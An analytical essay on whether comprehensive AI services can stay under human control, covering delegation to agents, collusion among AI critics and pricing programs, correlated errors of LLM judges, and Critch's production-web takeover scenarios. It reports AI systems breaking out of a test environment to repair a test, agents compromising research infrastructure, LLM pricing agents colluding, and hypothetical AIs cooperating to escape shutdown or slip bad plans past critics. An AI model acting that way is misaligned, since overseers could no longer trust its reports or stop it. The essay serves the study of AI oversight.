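Drexler argued that customers pay for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that none of these needs every possible ability at once. Comprehensive services can by definition do any task, so he thought anyone who believes a general agent could offer more must have misunderstood the definition or doubt that such services are feasible. He expected curiosity to lead some people to build general agents anyway, but he thought that military and economic competition didn't in themselves call for them.

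The only agents he thought unnecessary were general systems that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals. He counted stable agents with bounded tasks among the services and expected them to be useful.

The best-known case on the other side, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), predates his report. It compares tool AIs, which only give people answers to act on, with agent AIs, which act themselves. Gwern argues that people mostly want the result and have little use for the advice. An investor, for example, wants a "money pump" rather than excellent advice on which share to hold for the next few microseconds. Having a person approve each step also limits the speed of the whole process. If human approval takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. If a trading firm's staff account for half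 the delay, better software can at most double its speed.

Chess shows how people's share of the decisions can shrink. When people first teamed up with chess programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

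Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. He also gives a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, since it can always decline to act.

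The proof leaves out the drawbacks and dangers of the extra options. Most of the actions in these examples also end when the task does. For instance, a service with a noon deadline can still choose what to read before noon. The argument makes a convincing case for agency within bounded tasks, which Drexler had already allowed for, but it gives little reason to want agents whose goals have no end.

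The money pump is a harder case. Suppose a trader's services find 1,000 small deals a day, each worth $20 on average. If she spends five minutes checking each one, she can approve 96 in an eight-hour day and earn $1,920. An agent that closes every deal itself would earn her $20,000, but so would a bounded agent with a budget, a list of permitted deals and authority that expires at midnight. Nearly all the extra money comes from not having to approve each deal, and an open-ended goal adds almost nothing.

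The midnight limit means she misses any deal that takes longer than a day to pay off, and those may be the most profitable. She could extend the limit to a year, but then a shutdown along the way would interfere with far more of the agent's plans. She might also get tired of renewing the agent's authority and write a line of code to do it for her. Drexler never denied that people might want a money-making agent, but in his prediction he underestimates how useful a long horizon is to an owner and how little effort it takes to turn a series of short mandates into a permanent one.

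Personalisation could produce agents without anyone setting out to build one. Suppose customers prefer task-management software that learns their habits. The company that sells it might have it sort their tasks, then draft their documents, and eventually book their travel and negotiate with their suppliers. With each improvement, the software remembers more about each customer and does more without asking. It also loses one of the protections Drexler lists, because a service that forgets everything between jobs can't learn a customer's habits. The pressure to personalise varies by industry. A broadband supplier gains little from knowing its customers' goals, and a company that lives on advertising may struggle to win enough trust. A personal assistant can also remain easy to stop using. But its customers have long-term goals, so it has to plan further ahead to serve them well.

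### How much work do people give to agents?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that until June, the agents its research staff used had run for less time in total than the staff had worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour.

The November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished research tasks on their own.

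| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of jobs launching one, and 25 per cent of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Part of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). In the six months before the September report, people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

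The researchers nevertheless value these agents highly. OpenAI asked them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. In another internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. These choices were hypothetical and made by people who build the product, but the researchers also use AI heavily in practice. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices.

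Researchers use agents too heavily to approve every step. According to Infobae, agents work an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per calendar day. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking all of it would have less than three minutes for each hour of agent work. People instead check results and respond to problems. Even work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

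Other developers have the same incentives. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies deliberately make their models more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. It adds that training models to be effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not developers intend it. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test.

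The first prediction has therefore failed as a forecast about agents in general, because people who already have capable AI services still strongly want agents. It may still hold in the narrow form Drexler gave it. Researchers assigned each task in OpenAI's figures, and each task had an end, so the figures don't show how much anyone would gain by making the tasks open-ended.

### Fast choices and slow ones

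In his second prediction, Drexler conceded to Gwern's side that people will hand decisions to AI in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where whoever waits for a human decision loses. Strategy is different because the quality of a plan matters more than the speed of choosing it. A system that can make an excellent decision can also propose several excellent options, and little is lost by having a person choose between them. As decisions become more important, handing them over brings more risk and less benefit. Drexler therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removed them.

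He observed that a slow choice can still allow a fast response. American officials have planned and revised nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike within a very short time. In an emergency, a leader could also scan a list of good options and quickly pick one by instinct.

But the nuclear example also shows where the distinction fails, because a decision can be both fast and extremely high-stakes. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge whether the missiles on his screen were real, and he reported them as a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats this as an act of disobedience in a system that favoured protocol, and asks whether military AI could leave room for the same. The paper also argues that military leaders will inevitably conclude that AI should replace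 human operators, since it is faster and may be cheaper. It infers this from incentives, not from observing what commanders have actually handed over. Operators also make mostly tactical choices, which Drexler expected AI to take over anyway.

Competition can also force companies to decide faster. A board that takes two weeks to choose an annual plan spends about 4 per cent of the year deciding. If its rivals use AI to revise their plans every month and the board tries to match them, those two weeks take up nearly half of each cycle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing dependence, in which companies need more AI to keep up once AI-managed operations set the pace. Managers then lose their role because keeping them would put the company at an immediate disadvantage, even though nobody meant to surrender authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts similar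 pressure on decision-makers at every level, even if no AI system seeks power.

Drexler could reply that the board can approve a flexible plan once a year and let AI adjust it each month within limits the board sets. But the wider those limits are, the less the board itself decides, and a competitor with wider limits can respond to more events without asking its board.

The list of options is also a problem. Drexler suggested that services compare plans by Pareto criteria, dropping a plan only if another was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. That way, they wouldn't have to decide how much risk a given profit is worth. But this test removes fewer plans than one might expect. Suppose the services score a thousand plans, and the scores are random and independent across criteria.

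| Number of criteria | Average number of plans left |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |

If the criteria conflict, as profit and safety often do, even more plans remain. No board will compare 157 plans, so someone has to shorten the list, which still means weighing profit against risk. The board can keep this choice by setting the weights itself or by asking rival services for separate shortlists. If it just takes the first three plans it receives, the service that picked them has made much of the decision.

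The way services describe the options also matters. Gwern cites researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most, or present a plan in the most attractive light. Drexler accepted that competition might favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. His argument works best when several independent services write the options and the person choosing has time to question them.

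### Can control stay with people as ability grows?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest recent case that people can keep control of AI as it grows more capable. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but think people need to prevent those abilities from turning into power. They agree with Gwern that having a person approve every action is usually a bad method, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. But they regard that as one extreme, with complete delegation at the other and many forms of control in between.

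The owner of the online shop could use several of these. She could let the planner rent servers up to a fixed budget but give it no access to the program that runs the loop. She could also require every change to be reversible, install a circuit breaker that stops everything if spending jumps, and have a monitor alert her when something unusual happens. She would keep control of the shop while approving almost nothing from hour to hour.

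Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, helped by regulation, to keep such controls in place, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than its rivals. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety was part of the reason for these outcomes.

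They also give social media as a counterexample. Competition pushed companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds, and market forces did little to prevent the harms that critics blame on these feeds. One reason is that researchers still dispute what social media has caused, whereas a car crash is easy to trace to the car. Strategic decisions seem more like social media in this respect. A bad strategy may take years to fail, and by then the company can blame the economy, its rivals or bad luck. Market forces may therefore do the least to discourage careless use of AI in strategic decisions, which are the ones that matter most here.

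The argument also holds only if people remain useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that chess is one of the few real tasks in which a person working with AI can hardly do better than defer to it. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a company loses little by keeping a person in charge. But if running a company turns out to be more like chess, human corrections will on average make results worse, and companies that allow them will be at a competitive disadvantage.

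The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this assumption. The group, which publishes forecasts about AI, expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. It agrees that audits and monitors are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people more time. But ordinary computer security depends on the defender's own tools being on the defender's side and on attackers having limited resources. A spy agency can't count on either, so it has to worry about whether its agents are loyal as well as whether their passwords are secure. The group thinks that people overseeing systems much more capable than themselves would be in the same position.

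Its other objection doesn't depend on such powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor support their case for slow adoption with cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and expects these to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. This is perhaps the strongest answer, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and good controls in most companies won't help much if the few that matter most don't use them.

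However, people can use AI eagerly without handing over authority to it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan, and then decides what to prescribe, is doing what Drexler recommended.

### Who decides strategy now?

At OpenAI, one of those aggressive adopters, people still make the strategic decisions. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. The company had also used this authority even when that meant interrupting training. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It then paused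 reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

But some of the ideas that people choose between have begun to come from AI. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with every central idea, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that a person had come up with the main idea, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay better than AI at generating ideas for long.

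That is close to the division of labour Drexler predicted, and OpenAI's leaders say they want to keep it. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". But OpenAI is describing itself, and it has good reason to reassure the public. The amount of text agents write about planning is also a weak measure of their influence, because a strategy can fit on one page.

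The evidence about governments is weaker. The tariff rates that the United States announced in 2025 matched a method that four popular AI models recommended when asked how to set tariff policy. The AI Futures Project considers it plausible that officials had used AI. The government denies this but hasn't explained who calculated the rates. The group also cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but that figure doesn't show how many of them let AI decide policy.

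Leaders could also keep their formal authority but stop using it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post about an interview with Narayanan, reads him as expecting chief executives to defer to AI on most of their big decisions. If that reading is right, even a leading defender of human control expects executives to come close to ceding strategy to AI. One reply to the post points out that they could defer to many narrow systems. Keeping AI services separate would then not prevent the problem, because a company could follow one service on pricing, another on investments and a third on hiring, while its chief executive formally approved every decision.

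A company can test whether its reviewers really check an agent's proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if human approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than company policy states. A low rejection rate could mean either that the proposals are good or that nobody reads them. The paper therefore recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit proposals. It also recommends inserting proposals with serious errors, which the software blocks from taking effect, to see whether reviewers notice. A board could test itself in the same way by asking a rival service to plant a flawed plan among the good ones.

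*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests why companies might not want to know the result. It predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. Such a team could win because it is faster or more capable, even if its human members have come to rely on distorted information or no longer act on their own values. A company that slowed down to improve its human judgment could then lose business to one that hadn't.

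Judging by the evidence from OpenAI, the second prediction has held up better than the first, at least for formal authority. If it fails later, prepotent AI won't necessarily follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority, and it doesn't count dependence or temporary delegation as a permanent loss of control. A chief executive who has followed AI advice for ten years can still reject it tomorrow if she can find another way to run the company.

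## Could separate services collude against the people who use them?

A chief executive can reject bad advice from an AI system only if she knows it is bad. If the system makes thousands of recommendations a day, she will probably rely on other AI services to check them. The owner of the online shop likewise depends on critics to notice a plan that would make the loop harder to stop. If the critics did not report the plan, she could still end the program but would see no reason to. Collusion, in which separate AI systems act together against the aims of the people they serve, could therefore disable the checks without anyone noticing.

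Drexler devoted a section of his 2019 report to this problem. He wanted people to use very capable question-answering systems to work on AI safety, with some systems judging the answers of others. The usual objection was that they would cooperate to deceive people. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that any one of them might try, and asked how people could arrange them so that joint deception would fail.

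### Conditions that help or disrupt collusion

He listed five conditions that make collusion easier, along with their opposites. He argued that engineers have practical reasons to choose the opposites anyway.

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Why engineers would choose the disruptive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals improve the answers |
| The deception works even if some systems don't join | One defector ruins it | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
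| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Proposing and criticising are different jobs |
| Repeated decisions that every system can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden | Fixed systems without memory can handle each problem afresh |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Ignorance of many of them | Each system gets only the information its task needs |

Common knowledge means that every system knows the circumstances, knows that the others know them, and so on.

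Suppose the shop's planner proposes moving the backups somewhere the owner can't reach, and five critics from different suppliers review the plan. The planner needs all five to stay silent. Each critic sees the plan once and doesn't know what the others said. A critic that stayed silent as a favour could expect nothing in return, because the copy that reviews tomorrow's plan won't remember the favour.

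In a 2022 post, Drexler added a sixth pair of conditions: free communication, which helps collusion, and restricted channels, which disrupt it. He repeated the longer list in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested system.

The 2019 report also considers a worst case, in which systems are so capable that they infer each other's existence from very little information and all reason their way to cooperation. Drexler replied that such systems would also infer that some of the others had different knowledge and adversarial jobs, and would therefore conclude that joint deception was risky or infeasible.

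### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

Economists have tested several of these conditions by letting programs set prices. Competition is supposed to keep sellers' prices down, much as it is supposed to keep critics honest, and in both cases the customer loses if the rivals stop competing.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total profit it can expect if it charges price *a* in situation *s*, where the situation consists of recent prices. After each round, it updates the estimate it has just used:

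*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here π is the profit from this round, *s*′ is the new situation and α sets the speed of learning. The maximum is over the prices *a*′ that the program could charge next, and δ is the weight it gives to later profits.

In the basic experiment, two programs repeatedly set prices at the same time. They started with no knowledge of the market and couldn't send each other messages. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. The programs consistently learned to charge well above the competitive price, though somewhat less than a monopolist would. Each also learned to punish the other's price cuts by lowering its own price for a while, then gradually returning to the high price. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but remained substantial with three or four. Learning usually took hundreds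 of thousands of rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier.

A small calculation shows why the future matters. Suppose each seller earns 10 per round at the high price and 6 at the competitive price, and a seller that undercuts its rival earns 14 once. If the rival then charges the competitive price forever, keeping to the high price pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A service that cares only about its present answer has a δ of 0, so the threat of later punishment can't hold it to a bargain. This is good evidence for Drexler's preference for single decisions without memory, and it gives bounded goals a second use. In the other direction, *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models with persistent memory, acting as firms, divided markets between them without communicating directly.

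*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. That fits Drexler's claim that one outsider can spoil collusion, although margins alone aren't enough to tell how the programs kept prices up.

Language models need much less practice than Q-learning programs, because their training text already covers competition and cartels. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a study by Fish and colleagues in which language models set high prices without being told to collude. Keppo and colleagues note that changing the wording of the instructions affected the prices but didn't bring them down to the competitive level.

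Keppo and colleagues then varied the sellers. Their agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, received their own prices, sales and profits but not the rule that determined demand. A patient agent had instructions to maximise long-term profit, and a short-sighted one had instructions to maximise short-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
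| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this supports Drexler. Different aims, unequal information and larger numbers all reduced collusion. But three sellers colluded more profitably than two, so adding one more system doesn't always help. Using models of different sizes barely reduced collusion, because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. A company that has a small model check a larger one from the same family may therefore get little protection against collusion from the difference in size.

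Giving systems different jobs may not prevent collusion either. *Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso (2026) on how online platforms and their sellers can learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents, without any agreement. A planner and a critic could fall into a similar pattern if both benefited when a plan went through. For example, an operator might replace critics that delay too much work, which would reward critics for staying silent. Critics scored on the faults they find have less reason to cooperate with the planner, but more reason to raise false alarms.

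### Would more capable systems simply cooperate?

The pricing programs needed repeated rounds, which an operator can deny to critics. The best-known objection to Drexler's 2022 post doesn't depend on repetition and came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. He imagined twenty systems, all much smarter than people, that would each do better if all of them cooperated. Each could model the others' thinking, then cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. He thought it was hubris to expect people to set up conditions that would make such systems betray one another.

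The objection is about independence. If each of twenty critics had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a deception, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. If they all reasoned the same way and reached the same decision, the chance would be 0.7, the same as with one critic.

Drexler replied that he was denying only that collusion is inevitable. A critic would need something close to a theorem to dismiss every design built from several systems, and an example of a design that fails isn't enough. His logic is right, but developers have to choose a particular design and, as another commenter pointed out, they need to know how likely it is to work.

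One commenter in the discussion argued that AI systems with unrelated goals have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with people. Another replied that unrelated goals aren't necessarily opposed. Suppose two systems each want control of the same resources, and people may soon switch both off. If control is worth 1 to the system that gets it, and anything else is worth 0, then helping each other escape and tossing a coin for the resources is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer that to shutdown. This reason to cooperate disappears if each system loses exactly what the other gains, since the coin toss is then worth 0, the same as shutdown. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could produce such exactly opposed goals.

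However, Drexler's design doesn't need systems with exactly opposite goals if the critics' goals are bounded. A critic that cares only about finding faults in the current answer gains nothing from a share of next year's resources. Yudkowsky's argument applies to systems that do care about future resources, so the dispute partly depends on whether training on bounded tasks produces bounded goals. Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked how those systems would protect anyone from stronger ones built six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems to prepare defences before the stronger ones were built.

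A more immediate problem is that copies of a single model may collude. One commenter thought this reasonably likely, since copies might have no reason to betray one another. Drexler agreed that designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. He also suggested denying them a shared clock, so that they couldn't coordinate the timing of their actions, and rerunning a copy from a saved state to see how it behaves under different questioning. These precautions are useful, but many of today's services run on a handful of foundation models. Five critics with different names and instructions may all be copies of one model, and copies can fail together even when they aren't colluding.

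### One flaw in five checkers

Suppose five checkers each miss a fault 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same fault is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that a flaw common to all of them, such as a gap in their training data, silences all five at once. The chance becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.10

which is about 300 times as high. Out of 1,000 faults, about 100 would get past every checker, instead of fewer than one.

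| Checkers | No shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

If the checkers share a flaw, going from five to ten barely reduces the risk. Making each checker more careful doesn't help much either, unless it also removes the flaw. Even a 1 per cent chance of a shared flaw accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

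### How often do different models make the same mistake?

The benefit of hiring checkers from different companies depends on how much their models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, when random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second accurate model is less likely to catch those that remain.

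The researchers also used one model to grade others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

The closest real counterpart to the five checkers is a panel of nine models from seven families that Kohli (2026) tested in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' error rates ranged from 28 to 36 per cent. If their errors were independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would be about 0.04 out of 1,000. The actual number was 51.

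Kohli converted the overlap into a number of independent votes:

*n*_eff = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many judges with the same correlation someone added, the total could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Unanimity was also a poor guarantee. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and it was wrong on about 9 per cent of them, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

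Some of these items are ambiguous, and people disagree about them too, but Kohli found that the level of human disagreement on each item explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found the same problem in a much larger panel, where 32 models provided the equivalent of 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on similar tasks.

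The overlap also affects the kind of judgment a company's board would want from its advisers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasters have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies that size by √((1 + 2*r*)/3). This reduces the typical error by about 32 per cent when the correlation is 0.2 but only about 8 per cent when it is 0.77, so a board would learn little more from consulting all three companies' models than from consulting one.

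These studies measured unintentional mistakes, mostly on questions not designed to fool the models. A planner trying to get a bad plan approved might succeed more often than the averages suggest by looking for mistakes its critics share. Those mistakes may be easier to find if the planner runs on the same model as its critics.

Operators can reduce the overlap by choosing checkers that differ from one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links how often two models give the same wrong answer to hard science questions with an estimate of how differently they produce their answers. Li and colleagues show that variety needn't reduce accuracy. In panels of five or seven models, they replaced at most two of the strongest members with models that ranked 15th or lower individually. A measure of the variety in the panels' errors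 rose by 25 to 56 per cent, and the panels' accuracy rose slightly too, because the strongest models had largely been giving the same answers.

How the operator uses the checkers' answers also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. The critics Drexler proposes don't have to vote. Any one of them can object, and some model had the right answer to most of the questions that the majority got wrong.

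It is hard to tell which objections are right. If each of 15 critics wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound plans, independently of the others, about 54 per cent of sound plans will draw at least one objection. The shop's owner can cope with this when an objection is easy to check, as when a critic points to the line of a plan that copies the loop to a second machine. A board will find it much harder to judge a lone critic's warning that a profitable strategy will leave the company unable to change course in five years.

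## Could services become unstoppable together with no agent among them?

A board can get honest advice from every service it hires and still be part of an economy moving in a direction no board wants. In his 2019 report, Drexler called such movements tropisms, the biological term for growth steered by a stimulus, as when a plant bends towards light. He found that local incentives in an economy of services produce each of the instrumental goals that writers on AI risk expect of a capable agent.

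| Tendency of the whole economy | Local incentive behind it |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Operators keep software that works and scrap software that disrupts its own operation |
| Keeping goals intact | Customers need systems that nobody has tampered with, so they pay for security |
| Greater intelligence | Research projects, each with its own end, produce more capable AI |
| Better technology | Competition rewards better hardware and software |
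| More resources | Services earn money by being useful, or obtain it by theft or fraud |

Suppose customers leave hosting companies that have outages, so each company buys generators and spreads its machines over more sites. None of the companies is trying to make AI hard to switch off, and every purchase is a bounded task. Even so, after ten years, AI services as a whole are much harder to interrupt.

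Drexler warned against treating such tendencies as the will of a superintelligent agent. He compared this to attributing a will to an ecosystem or an economy, which can be useful but doesn't make either one equivalent to an agent. He also rejected the idea that a diffuse system might turn itself into an agent to pursue these goals, because that assumes it already acts like one.

This is a good answer to anyone who suspects a hidden agent, and it matters in practice because an economy without a will can't discover and prepare for a plan to shut it down. But AI can be prepotent without a will, because the definition of prepotence concerns only effects. Critch and Krueger also argue that AI could cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. Drexler himself thought that unconstrained profit maximisation by autonomous corporations could create enormous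 risks, and Critch later wrote a story about companies of roughly this kind.

### Processes that outlast their participants

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, starts with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because the group reaches the restaurant whoever is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote as tkgilbert that in such processes roles, such as producer and consumer, explain more than particular agents do. To predict what a market will do, one should ask whether it has monopolies, unions and effective regulation before asking what any one firm intends.

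Stopping one participant may achieve little. Suppose 20 companies compete, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance in a given year of handing its management over to software. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If campaigners persuade half of the companies to promise never to go first, the chance is still about 65 per cent. Once one company has cut its costs this way, the others, including those that made the promise, must follow or lose customers.

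Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop. A thermostat turns on the heat when a room gets too cold, and competition similarly moves business from firms that slow down to firms that don't. He advises against treating this process as an agent. He also thinks some of these processes are good, such as a market in which private regulators compete to provide better rules for AI. He recommends looking for ways to change the structure. For example, it can be easier to persuade a whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave the group.

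### The production web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and technology companies turn it into assistants for managers. The assistants study a firm's cash flow and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff by itself. Firms that let it do so gain an advantage because they negotiate faster, handle more deals at once and find more creative terms. Other firms fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes reaches the chief executive's job.

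The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, then start trading mainly with one another. New manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything given raw materials, electricity, a site and a few 3D printers. Together these companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

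People lose track of what the web is doing before they lose control of it. Banks run by people are too slow for it, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators no longer have payment records to audit. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so harm is hard to prove under competition law based on consumer welfare. Even board members can't tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually people realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too necessary for basic needs for people to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

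Critch retells the story with engineers' jobs going first, and it ends the same way. In another version, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. The stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

Collective certainty is close to the universal agreement assumed in strict unstoppability, so Critch evidently means that even a united humanity would fail. But not all his reasons support this. If the facilities meet people's basic needs, closing them would do terrible harm, but people could still do it. If they are widespread, closing them would take longer. Only the defences could defeat everyone acting together, and in the first version Critch doesn't explain who built them or whose orders they follow. As long as people run the mines and power stations,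 they can also agree to stop supplying the web. The web therefore becomes strictly unstoppable only when it can supply itself and its defences no longer obey anyone.

The version with automated banks has an earlier turning point. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on those companies to survive. A civil war requires people on both sides, so at this stage the web is unstoppable only in practice.

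It isn't clear that bounded services could get past that stage. A service that guards a factory for one night has a bounded task, and a short program can renew its contract every evening. But if the guards stand down when the factory's owner tells them to, they can't protect it from people trying to stop it when the owner is one of them. The factory would be unstoppable only if the guards ignored the owner or nobody was left with the authority to instruct them.

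### When programs move too fast for people

The fastest version of the story takes little more than a year. A company releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that run businesses and make deals without managers. Dozens exist by day 60. By day 90, many can predict the behaviour of human institutions extremely reliably, and some soon start anonymous news sites that publish true information, timed to help them win business. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. Within six months they are paying for large, well-defended facilities, and they later give away houses, cars and yachts to discourage opposition.

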